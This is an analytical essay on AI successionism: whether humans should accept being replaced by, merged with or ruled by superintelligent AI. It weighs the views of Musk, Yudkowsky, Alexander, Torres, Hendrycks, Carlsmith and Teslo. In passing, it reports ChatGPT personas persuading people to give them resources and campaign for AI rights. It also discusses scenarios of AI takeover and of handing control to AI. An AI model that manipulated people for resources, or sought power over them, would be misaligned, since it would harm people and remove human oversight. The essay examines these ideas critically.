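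Afterwards a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist there wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution, and so of ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AIs have learned from human writing. Other guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going.

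Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". Her report is good evidence that it has adherents inside important companies, but Faggella chose the guests, and Carson's presence shows that not all of them agreed with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is more cautious. Futurism reports that he thinks few people hold the belief, but that those who do have very influential positions.

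### Musk's bootloader

In a 2014 tweet, which Quotewise reproduces, Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. Musk sounded pleased in an October 5, 2026 post, which Torres reprints, where he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

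The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found this terrifying and concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines, as Torres had long warned. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed views he had been hiding. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species.

The post doesn't mention what happens to humans once the superintelligence has left for the stars. Musk was clearer in two later interviews. On October 20, in a conversation that 虎嗅网 also translated, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not stay in control of minds a million times smarter than theirs. He expected such minds to watch us from a distance, like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In the December interview, he said that humans should not give way to AI. In 虎嗅网's version, he argued that they should remain as a backstop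 because nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is. The future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish.

On this evidence, Musk predicts a loss of control and wants humans to survive it, so Marcus's reading goes too far. His critics still have some reason to worry. A backstop is useful only while the main system might fail, so if AI proved reliable, this reason for keeping humans would no longer apply. Musk also says he is on humanity's side, which is a better reason because it doesn't depend on humans being useful.

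### Why rationalists expect an empty future

Successionists often assume that a mind far cleverer than ours would also have better aims. Rationalists disagree because they think of intelligence as skill in achieving goals, and they think a very skilled mind could have almost any goals. Bostrom, for example, describes a brilliant machine with no good aims that turns the solar system into a calculator.

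In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could ruin the rest. An AI that shared everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time, in every galaxy it could reach. He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. He grants that people who would give up control of the future are trying to be broad-minded, but he argues that the strange and wonderful minds they imagine are curious, playful and drawn to beauty, and that most possible minds would have none of these traits.

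Alexander describes an optimistic and a pessimistic future. In the first, AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams, some people merge with them, and together they settle the galaxy and make art that we would find as baffling as a caveman would find *Ulysses*. In the second, an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between. Whether he could accept it depends on whether the AIs are conscious, are distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't think we can count on any of these. Consciousness might accompany only a few of the many useful ways to process information, and music seems to be a by-product of how human brains work.

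Verdon says there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because they would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against conscious ones. But he offers no evidence that consciousness makes a mind more efficient. Even if it did, a conscious winner might still spend eternity repeating a single experience, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

The rationalist argument also has a gap, because Yudkowsky wrote before anyone had trained large AI models on human writing, and models trained that way are not random picks from all possible minds. The researcher on the hotel balcony was relying on this when he said that the human spirit would live on. But an AI can know what people value without caring about it, so we need experiments to find out how much it has inherited. Kulveit warns against judging this by how persuasive an AI is. Some ChatGPT personas have already talked people into giving them resources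 and campaigning for AI rights, which shows skill at persuasion but no advance in moral philosophy.

Taken strictly, the fragility argument also implies that leaving the future to other people is dangerous, because their values differ from ours in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this problem in a series of essays.

Kulveit also has a theory about why successionism spreads. People who build AI have usually heard that it might kill everyone, and they want to think well of themselves. Successionism relieves this tension by letting them see a possible catastrophe as a heroic achievement. A commenter on LessWrong objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same post about people who fear AI. The objection is fair, and Kulveit admits that his theory doesn't bear on whether successionism is true. He addresses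 that question in an appendix, where he argues that successionists defend a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then slide to a much bolder one, that whatever succession we get by default will be good.

### Losing humans or losing human values?

The argument that human values are fragile is an objection only to successors with the wrong values. If an AI cared about everything that Yudkowsky thinks worth caring about, the argument would give no reason to deny it the galaxies, whatever it was made of. In Alexander's optimistic story, ordinary humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they find sexbots more fun than relationships. Alexander can imagine siding with the AIs in that future, which bears out Torres's suspicion that some opponents of an AI takeover wouldn't much mind the end of Homo sapiens.

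Alexander has a second objection, which applies even to AIs with excellent values. Suppose an alien fleet, more advanced than we are and just as conscious, is on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. Alexander would still fight the aliens, and bets that Page would too. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and newcomers don't cancel those rights, however impressive they are. This objection rules out murder but not a peaceful decline, and Alexander writes that he would be "most willing" to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

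Kulveit comes closer to defending humanity for its own sake. He argues that handing the future to AI would probably require force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit it. He also argues that people alive today have no right to make an irreversible choice for everyone who might come after them. He thinks humanity could become far wiser and should do so first, though he allows that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over the future after long reflection.

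Successionists can reply that our biological descendants in 10,000 years may have values as foreign to us as an AI's. If only values matter, it's unclear why those descendants should take priority over AI. If descent matters too, rationalists need to add that claim, which isn't part of the fragility argument. Still, rationalists who can't rule out every possible successor are making a much weaker claim than pro-extinctionists, whom Torres defines as people who think the world would be better without our species.

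### A quarrel among pro-extinctionists?

Torres replied to Samuel's article in October 2026, arguing that journalists who write only about AI successionists give the impression that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants humanity to survive. Successionists want to build new, autonomous AIs that would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". According to Torres, most TESCREALists dislike that idea because they want posthumans to be transformed versions of us. They hope that an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres calls this a dispute within the pro-extinctionist camp and expects more public arguments over which kind of pro-extinctionism is best.

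The disagreement is real, and the people involved describe it similarly. Verdon contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, and Samuel found both camps on the hotel balcony. Torres is also right that someone can reject AI successionism without wanting ordinary humans to remain.

But to call it a quarrel among pro-extinctionists, Torres has to assume that people who want to transform themselves also want everyone else gone. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that we must merge with machines to survive. Altman also signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitized if he dies too soon, but that plan involves only his own brain. Apart from a remark by Yudkowsky about whether humans might be too sad to keep, Torres mostly relies on the prediction that posthumans would have no use for us, which isn't evidence of what Altman wants.

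Torres also assumes that ancestry divides the two sides, whereas for the rationalists it is values. Yudkowsky's test is whether a successor cares about the right things, so an AI with no human ancestor could pass it and an uploaded human could fail. Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI in any numbers. He points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. So the successors Alexander could accept would mostly be separate beings rather than transformed humans. By Torres's test that puts him near the successionists, although he wrote the essay to criticize their complacency.

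Some successionists don't fit either category. Sutton's forecast includes augmented humans, and the biologist in New York wanted people to merge with AI first and free it from human control afterwards. Whether any of these people favor replacement depends on what they want for humans who decline to change, and someone could hope for either displacement or transformation without having decided that.

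## Can one want posthumans and still want humans to survive?

Torres doubts that it matters what anyone wants for the humans who decline to change. A person can sincerely hope that they will live on beside posthumans, but Torres thinks they would die out anyway. The reasoning in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a 2025 essay by Torres, and in the October 2026 post on AI successionism goes like this:

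1. Posthumans would do everything better than humans, including science, business and government.
2. Humans would therefore have nothing to offer them.
3. Humans would go on using land, energy and materials.
4. Posthumans could do more with those resources.
5. They would therefore have good reason to get rid of us, and sooner or later they would.

Torres takes the point about resources from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who thinks we ought to engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use what we leave behind. Torres turns this recommendation into a prediction.

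Torres also uses the term "extinction neutralism" for not caring whether humans survive once posthumans exist. Torres says that nearly everyone in the movements is a neutralist, a pro-extinctionist or somewhere in between, and that neutralism and pro-extinctionism are "essentially indistinguishable" in practice. In Torres's view, our survival would matter as little to posthumans as the white rhino's survival matters to our economy.

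The rhino is an awkward example because people spend money to keep it alive. Conservationists brought the southern white rhino back from fewer than a hundred animals to more than ten thousand, partly because landowners could earn money from tourists and hunters. Humans might have nothing similar to offer posthumans, but donors also paid to protect rhinos because they wanted them to exist. Despite such efforts, poachers and wars reduced the northern white rhino to two females.

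Torres's forecast holds only if posthumans want what humans have and nothing stops them from taking it, whether their own values, their laws or a bargain with us. It isn't enough for humans to be useless to them. In a 2023 conversation, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would need to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us, but he thought that getting it to care even that much was as hard as getting it to care completely. If he is right, the forecast is plausible for an AI with the wrong goals and much less plausible for one that shares ours. But the forecast becomes more likely over longer periods, because humans would have to be safe in every century and posthumans could change their minds.

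Torres has a separate argument that doesn't depend on humans being useless. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, because the system would keep rewriting its own code. Torres concludes that nothing could protect us, "or even our posthuman descendants", from it forever. This is a reason never to build superintelligence, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the people who want one also want humans gone.

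One could distinguish the coexistence view from neutralism by asking how much a person would give up to keep ordinary humans around. Someone with the coexistence view would give up part of what posthumans might otherwise have, while a neutralist would give up nothing. This difference should show in practice, because someone who cares whether humans survive will want protections in place before anyone builds a posthuman, and a neutralist won't bother. The two views have the same outcome only if no protection could work. Someone who believed Torres's forecast and still went ahead with creating posthumans would deserve much of Torres's criticism, even without wishing anyone dead.

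### What Amodei and Yudkowsky said

Dario Amodei's remarks come from his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls a warning about AI's risks. In the lines that Torres quotes, Amodei writes that very fast medical progress might greatly lengthen our lives, with "a chance" of radical changes to human biology. He adds that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though they carry risks. Torres, not Amodei, then comments in brackets that these are risks "we'll need to overcome, because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal". By November, Torres was claiming that Amodei predicts superintelligence will make all this possible within three to eight years, but Amodei wrote only "might someday" in the sentence about uploads.

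The quoted lines show that Amodei takes posthumans seriously and perhaps hopes for them, but they don't mention people who would rather stay as they are. Torres attributes the replacement view to him by relying on the forecast that humans would soon die out. Amodei would have to believe that forecast too, and even then he might regret the extinction, just as people can want cars without wanting road deaths. It's fair to ask Amodei what would protect unmodified humans, but Torres's guess that he would "probably never publicly say" they should die out doesn't answer that question.

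The evidence about Yudkowsky is better, though Torres's quotation distorts it. *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* is a transcript of the same 2023 conversation, a question session for listeners of a cryptocurrency podcast. At the end, the host, Ryan Sean Adams, asked Yudkowsky to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and coexisting with superintelligent AI, and to explain how that had happened.

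Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence", which he thought came from a bad analogy with humans and cows. He said that if humans were alive at all, someone had solved alignment and the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them". He then wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children when one could have transhuman children instead. He could see the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But creating a new person with those limits seemed different to him, and he compared it, in crude language, to deliberately having a disabled child. After that, he asked whether humans in their present form should be around, and whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways". He added that he had friends who disagreed with him "so much about this point".

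In the October 2026 post, Torres adds the words "to keep around" to the end of Yudkowsky's question. They make it sound as if Yudkowsky was thinking of disposing of living people, when he had just defended their right to stay human. The 2025 essay quotes more of the passage, including that defense, but leaves out the mention of friends who disagree. It also presents a line about clearing "all the humans off the Earth" as a callous proposal. Yudkowsky was imagining that people might be sentimental enough about the planet to keep it as a park while everyone lived elsewhere. He didn't say what would happen to someone who refused to leave.

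Even in context, the passage supports Torres's argument. If living people may stay human but all new children should be transhuman, Homo sapiens ends with the last person who turned down the upgrades. That might take a very long time, and nobody would have to be killed, but it is still replacement. Yudkowsky asked whether this would be right and seemed inclined to think so. He described a happy future of "beings of light" living in a sun-powered computer, and said this was what the "whole old crew" had always fought for. His friends disagreed with him, which is a reason not to assume that the rest of the crew shares his doubts about human children.

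Torres also quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the organism wouldn't be better. In another remark Torres quotes, he told Faggella, who wants a worthy AI successor, that he would "ultimately" sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. He insisted that we don't face this choice. His answer shows that he ranks the right posthumans above the survival of everyone alive, which most people would find appalling. It doesn't show whether he would choose coexistence if he could have it, because the hypothetical rules that out.

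### The right to stay as you are

Transhumanists have long said that people who don't want to change should be free to decide for themselves. Max More, who founded Extropianism, included self-transformation, self-direction and an open society among its principles. He used the term "morphological freedom" for people's freedom to alter their own bodies. The philosopher Anders Sandberg later argued that this freedom must include the right to refuse, since someone who owns their body can leave it alone. Individual choice is also the natural reply to the charge of eugenics, because More wants each person to decide what to become, whereas the eugenicists of the twentieth century had governments decide who could have children.

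The right to refuse protects people from force but not from competition. If most workers improved their memories, the rest might have to follow or lose their jobs. Parents would also choose on behalf of children who can't consent. And nobody can opt out of living in a world that contains a superintelligence. More's principle applies much more easily to a person who wants a better memory than to a company that wants to build a new kind of mind.

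James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, would deal with competition through politics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he set out a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments ensure that enhancements are safe and available to everyone, and in which rights belong to persons, human or not. He thinks the TESCREAL acronym leaves this tradition out. In an essay, he and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, accuse its users of thinking like conspiracy theorists by bundling separate philosophies together and attributing them to a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. The notes for Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a podcast episode with both men, suggest that they also think it is a mistake to worry about future transhumanism while today's technologies need attention, and that they want an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

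Some effective altruists thought it was unfair to call the critics' view a conspiracy theory, because the movements do overlap and nearly every label in the acronym fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But Hughes needs to show only that a person can be a transhumanist and want strong public protection for everyone, including the unenhanced, and his own writing does so. His scheme is harder to defend once minds can be copied, because digital persons could then outvote everyone else, as Shulman and Bostrom warned.

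### Fairness between different kinds of minds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what humans and AIs would owe each other in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series. He opens with Timothy Treadwell, who spent his summers among Alaska's grizzly bears because he loved them, until a bear killed and ate him. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures so unlike himself but thinks he misjudged them. We could make the same mistake with AIs, or the opposite one of treating beings that can suffer as mere tools or enemies.

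Much of the series concerns an urge to control the future, which Carlsmith finds in Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. The argument applies to other people as well as to AIs, since people's values also differ, and the differences might grow enormous if each person could reshape a galaxy. Anyone who followed this reasoning consistently would try to grab as much power over the future as they could before somebody else did. Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but he worries that someone who thinks this way resembles the paperclip-making AI they fear.

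He points out that people with different values already share a world. They have property, rights and elections, they compromise, and they put up with neighbors whose tastes they find ridiculous. We object to the paperclip maximizer mostly because it kills people and takes their things, and much less because it likes paperclips. An AI with odd tastes that kept to its own share and respected everyone else's might make a tolerable neighbor. Humans would have obligations too, because if AIs have interests that matter, we can't make them and use them however we please.

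Carlsmith still thinks we can respect AIs without handing the future over to them. The rules that forbid us to mistreat AIs also entitle us to defend ourselves if they try to kill us or seize power. We can also be tolerant and still care about what the future contains. In any case, we can't be bystanders, because we are making these minds and how we train them affects what they value.

Carlsmith offers a reason for powerful beings to let useless ones live, which Torres's forecast leaves out. We don't think a rich man may take a pensioner's house just because he would make better use of it. But people follow such rules partly because they are roughly equal in strength and need one another. A superintelligence with nothing to fear from us would have to care about fairness for its own sake, so Carlsmith's hope depends on alignment almost as much as Yudkowsky's does.

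### Would utilitarians take the gamble?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks worries that some people at AI companies would put total wellbeing ahead of such rules. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. His argument starts from Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that, under simple utilitarianism, AIs should get all the resources if they can turn them into more wellbeing than humans can.

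Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would risk. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian might call this "lock-in" and think of all the happy AIs who would never exist because of it. If they also thought the AIs had good values, they might release some that could take over, and accept a chance that humans would die out. Such a person would be gambling with other people's lives. That accusation differs from Torres's and is in some ways easier to believe.

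His evidence varies in quality. Some of it is that certain effective altruists and Anthropic employees have lived together or married, which shows only that they know each other. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one man's estimates, and they imply that a large majority holds neither view.

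According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans vanished and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, the hx-risk would have been large and the x-risk negligible. A researcher can worry about both, but Hendrycks assumes that utilitarians treat hx-risk as an afterthought.

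One answer from effective altruists was that Hendrycks never shows that impartiality is wrong and simply dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners would have. The comparison is a good warning against rejecting a principle because it harms one's own interests. But abolition took away a power that the owners had no right to, while replacement would take people's lives. An appalling conclusion is also normally some evidence against the theory that produces it.

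Critics also objected to Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This sounds like common sense when the example is a parent and child, but it sounds worse if people feel closer to their own sex or race. One critic read a table in the Eigenism paper as giving the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

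Another reply was that succession is a poor argument for building superintelligence, even for someone who would love a universe of happy AIs. A misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal and care no more about AI wellbeing than about ours. So a utilitarian has to solve alignment first, and after that has no obvious reason not to keep humans too. This reply works well against anyone who wants to rush ahead, but less well in the vote scenario, where the utilitarians believe the AIs already have the right values.

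Other effective altruists said that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in charge, because AIs may feel nothing or may mostly suffer. That is a real reason for caution today, but it would no longer apply if someone showed that AIs were happy. Hendrycks could answer the reply that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing extinction by asking which kind of extinction they mean. One person who disagreed with his conclusions still granted that some effective altruists "do think like that sometimes".

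Hendrycks wants the US government to block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" once AI can do more of its own development. That would target people for their moral theory, although the danger he describes comes from what they might do. A rule against releasing AIs in defiance of a public vote would cover the same case, whatever the person releasing them believed.

### Alive but not in charge

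People could lose control of the world and still survive. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man at one of the big AI labs who expects this. He thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, and the only future he sees for humanity is permanent rule by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He told Teslo that he wouldn't choose this outcome, but that it is much better than what he fears most, "which is that we might all die".

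This man ranks extinction last, so he is not a pro-extinctionist. But he is helping to build what he says nobody can stop, and his belief that it is inevitable does little to excuse him. He is one anonymous employee, but Teslo reports that his attitude is common in San Francisco, where many see handing control to a kind AI as one of the better outcomes. Most of the people Teslo met want humanity to survive. Teslo has also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for something better to replace all humans, but doesn't think this view is popular.

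The plan, called "handover", has respectable supporters. Scott Alexander has described several versions and, as Teslo reads him, prefers the one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, also ends with people willingly giving power to AIs they have come to trust. Alexander's wording counts against Torres's view that he is a pro-extinctionist, because it assumes that humanity would still exist after the handover.

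People who say they want humanity to survive may not mean survival on these terms. Teslo asks when most of humanity agreed to such a world, what democracy would mean in it, and how people would still be useful to one another. Torres thinks that supporters of handover haven't worked out how it would happen when almost nobody wants AIs to rule. Torres offers the hypothesis that it could lead to war, but advocates only debate and persuasion.

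Handover also makes the forecast at the start of this section harder to dismiss. As long as humans hold power, they can insist on a share of resources, however small. Once they give it up, their survival depends entirely on the AI's goals. Alexander's condition for handover is that people first make sure the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. If people wrongly judged the AI to be aligned, they would no longer be able to take power back.
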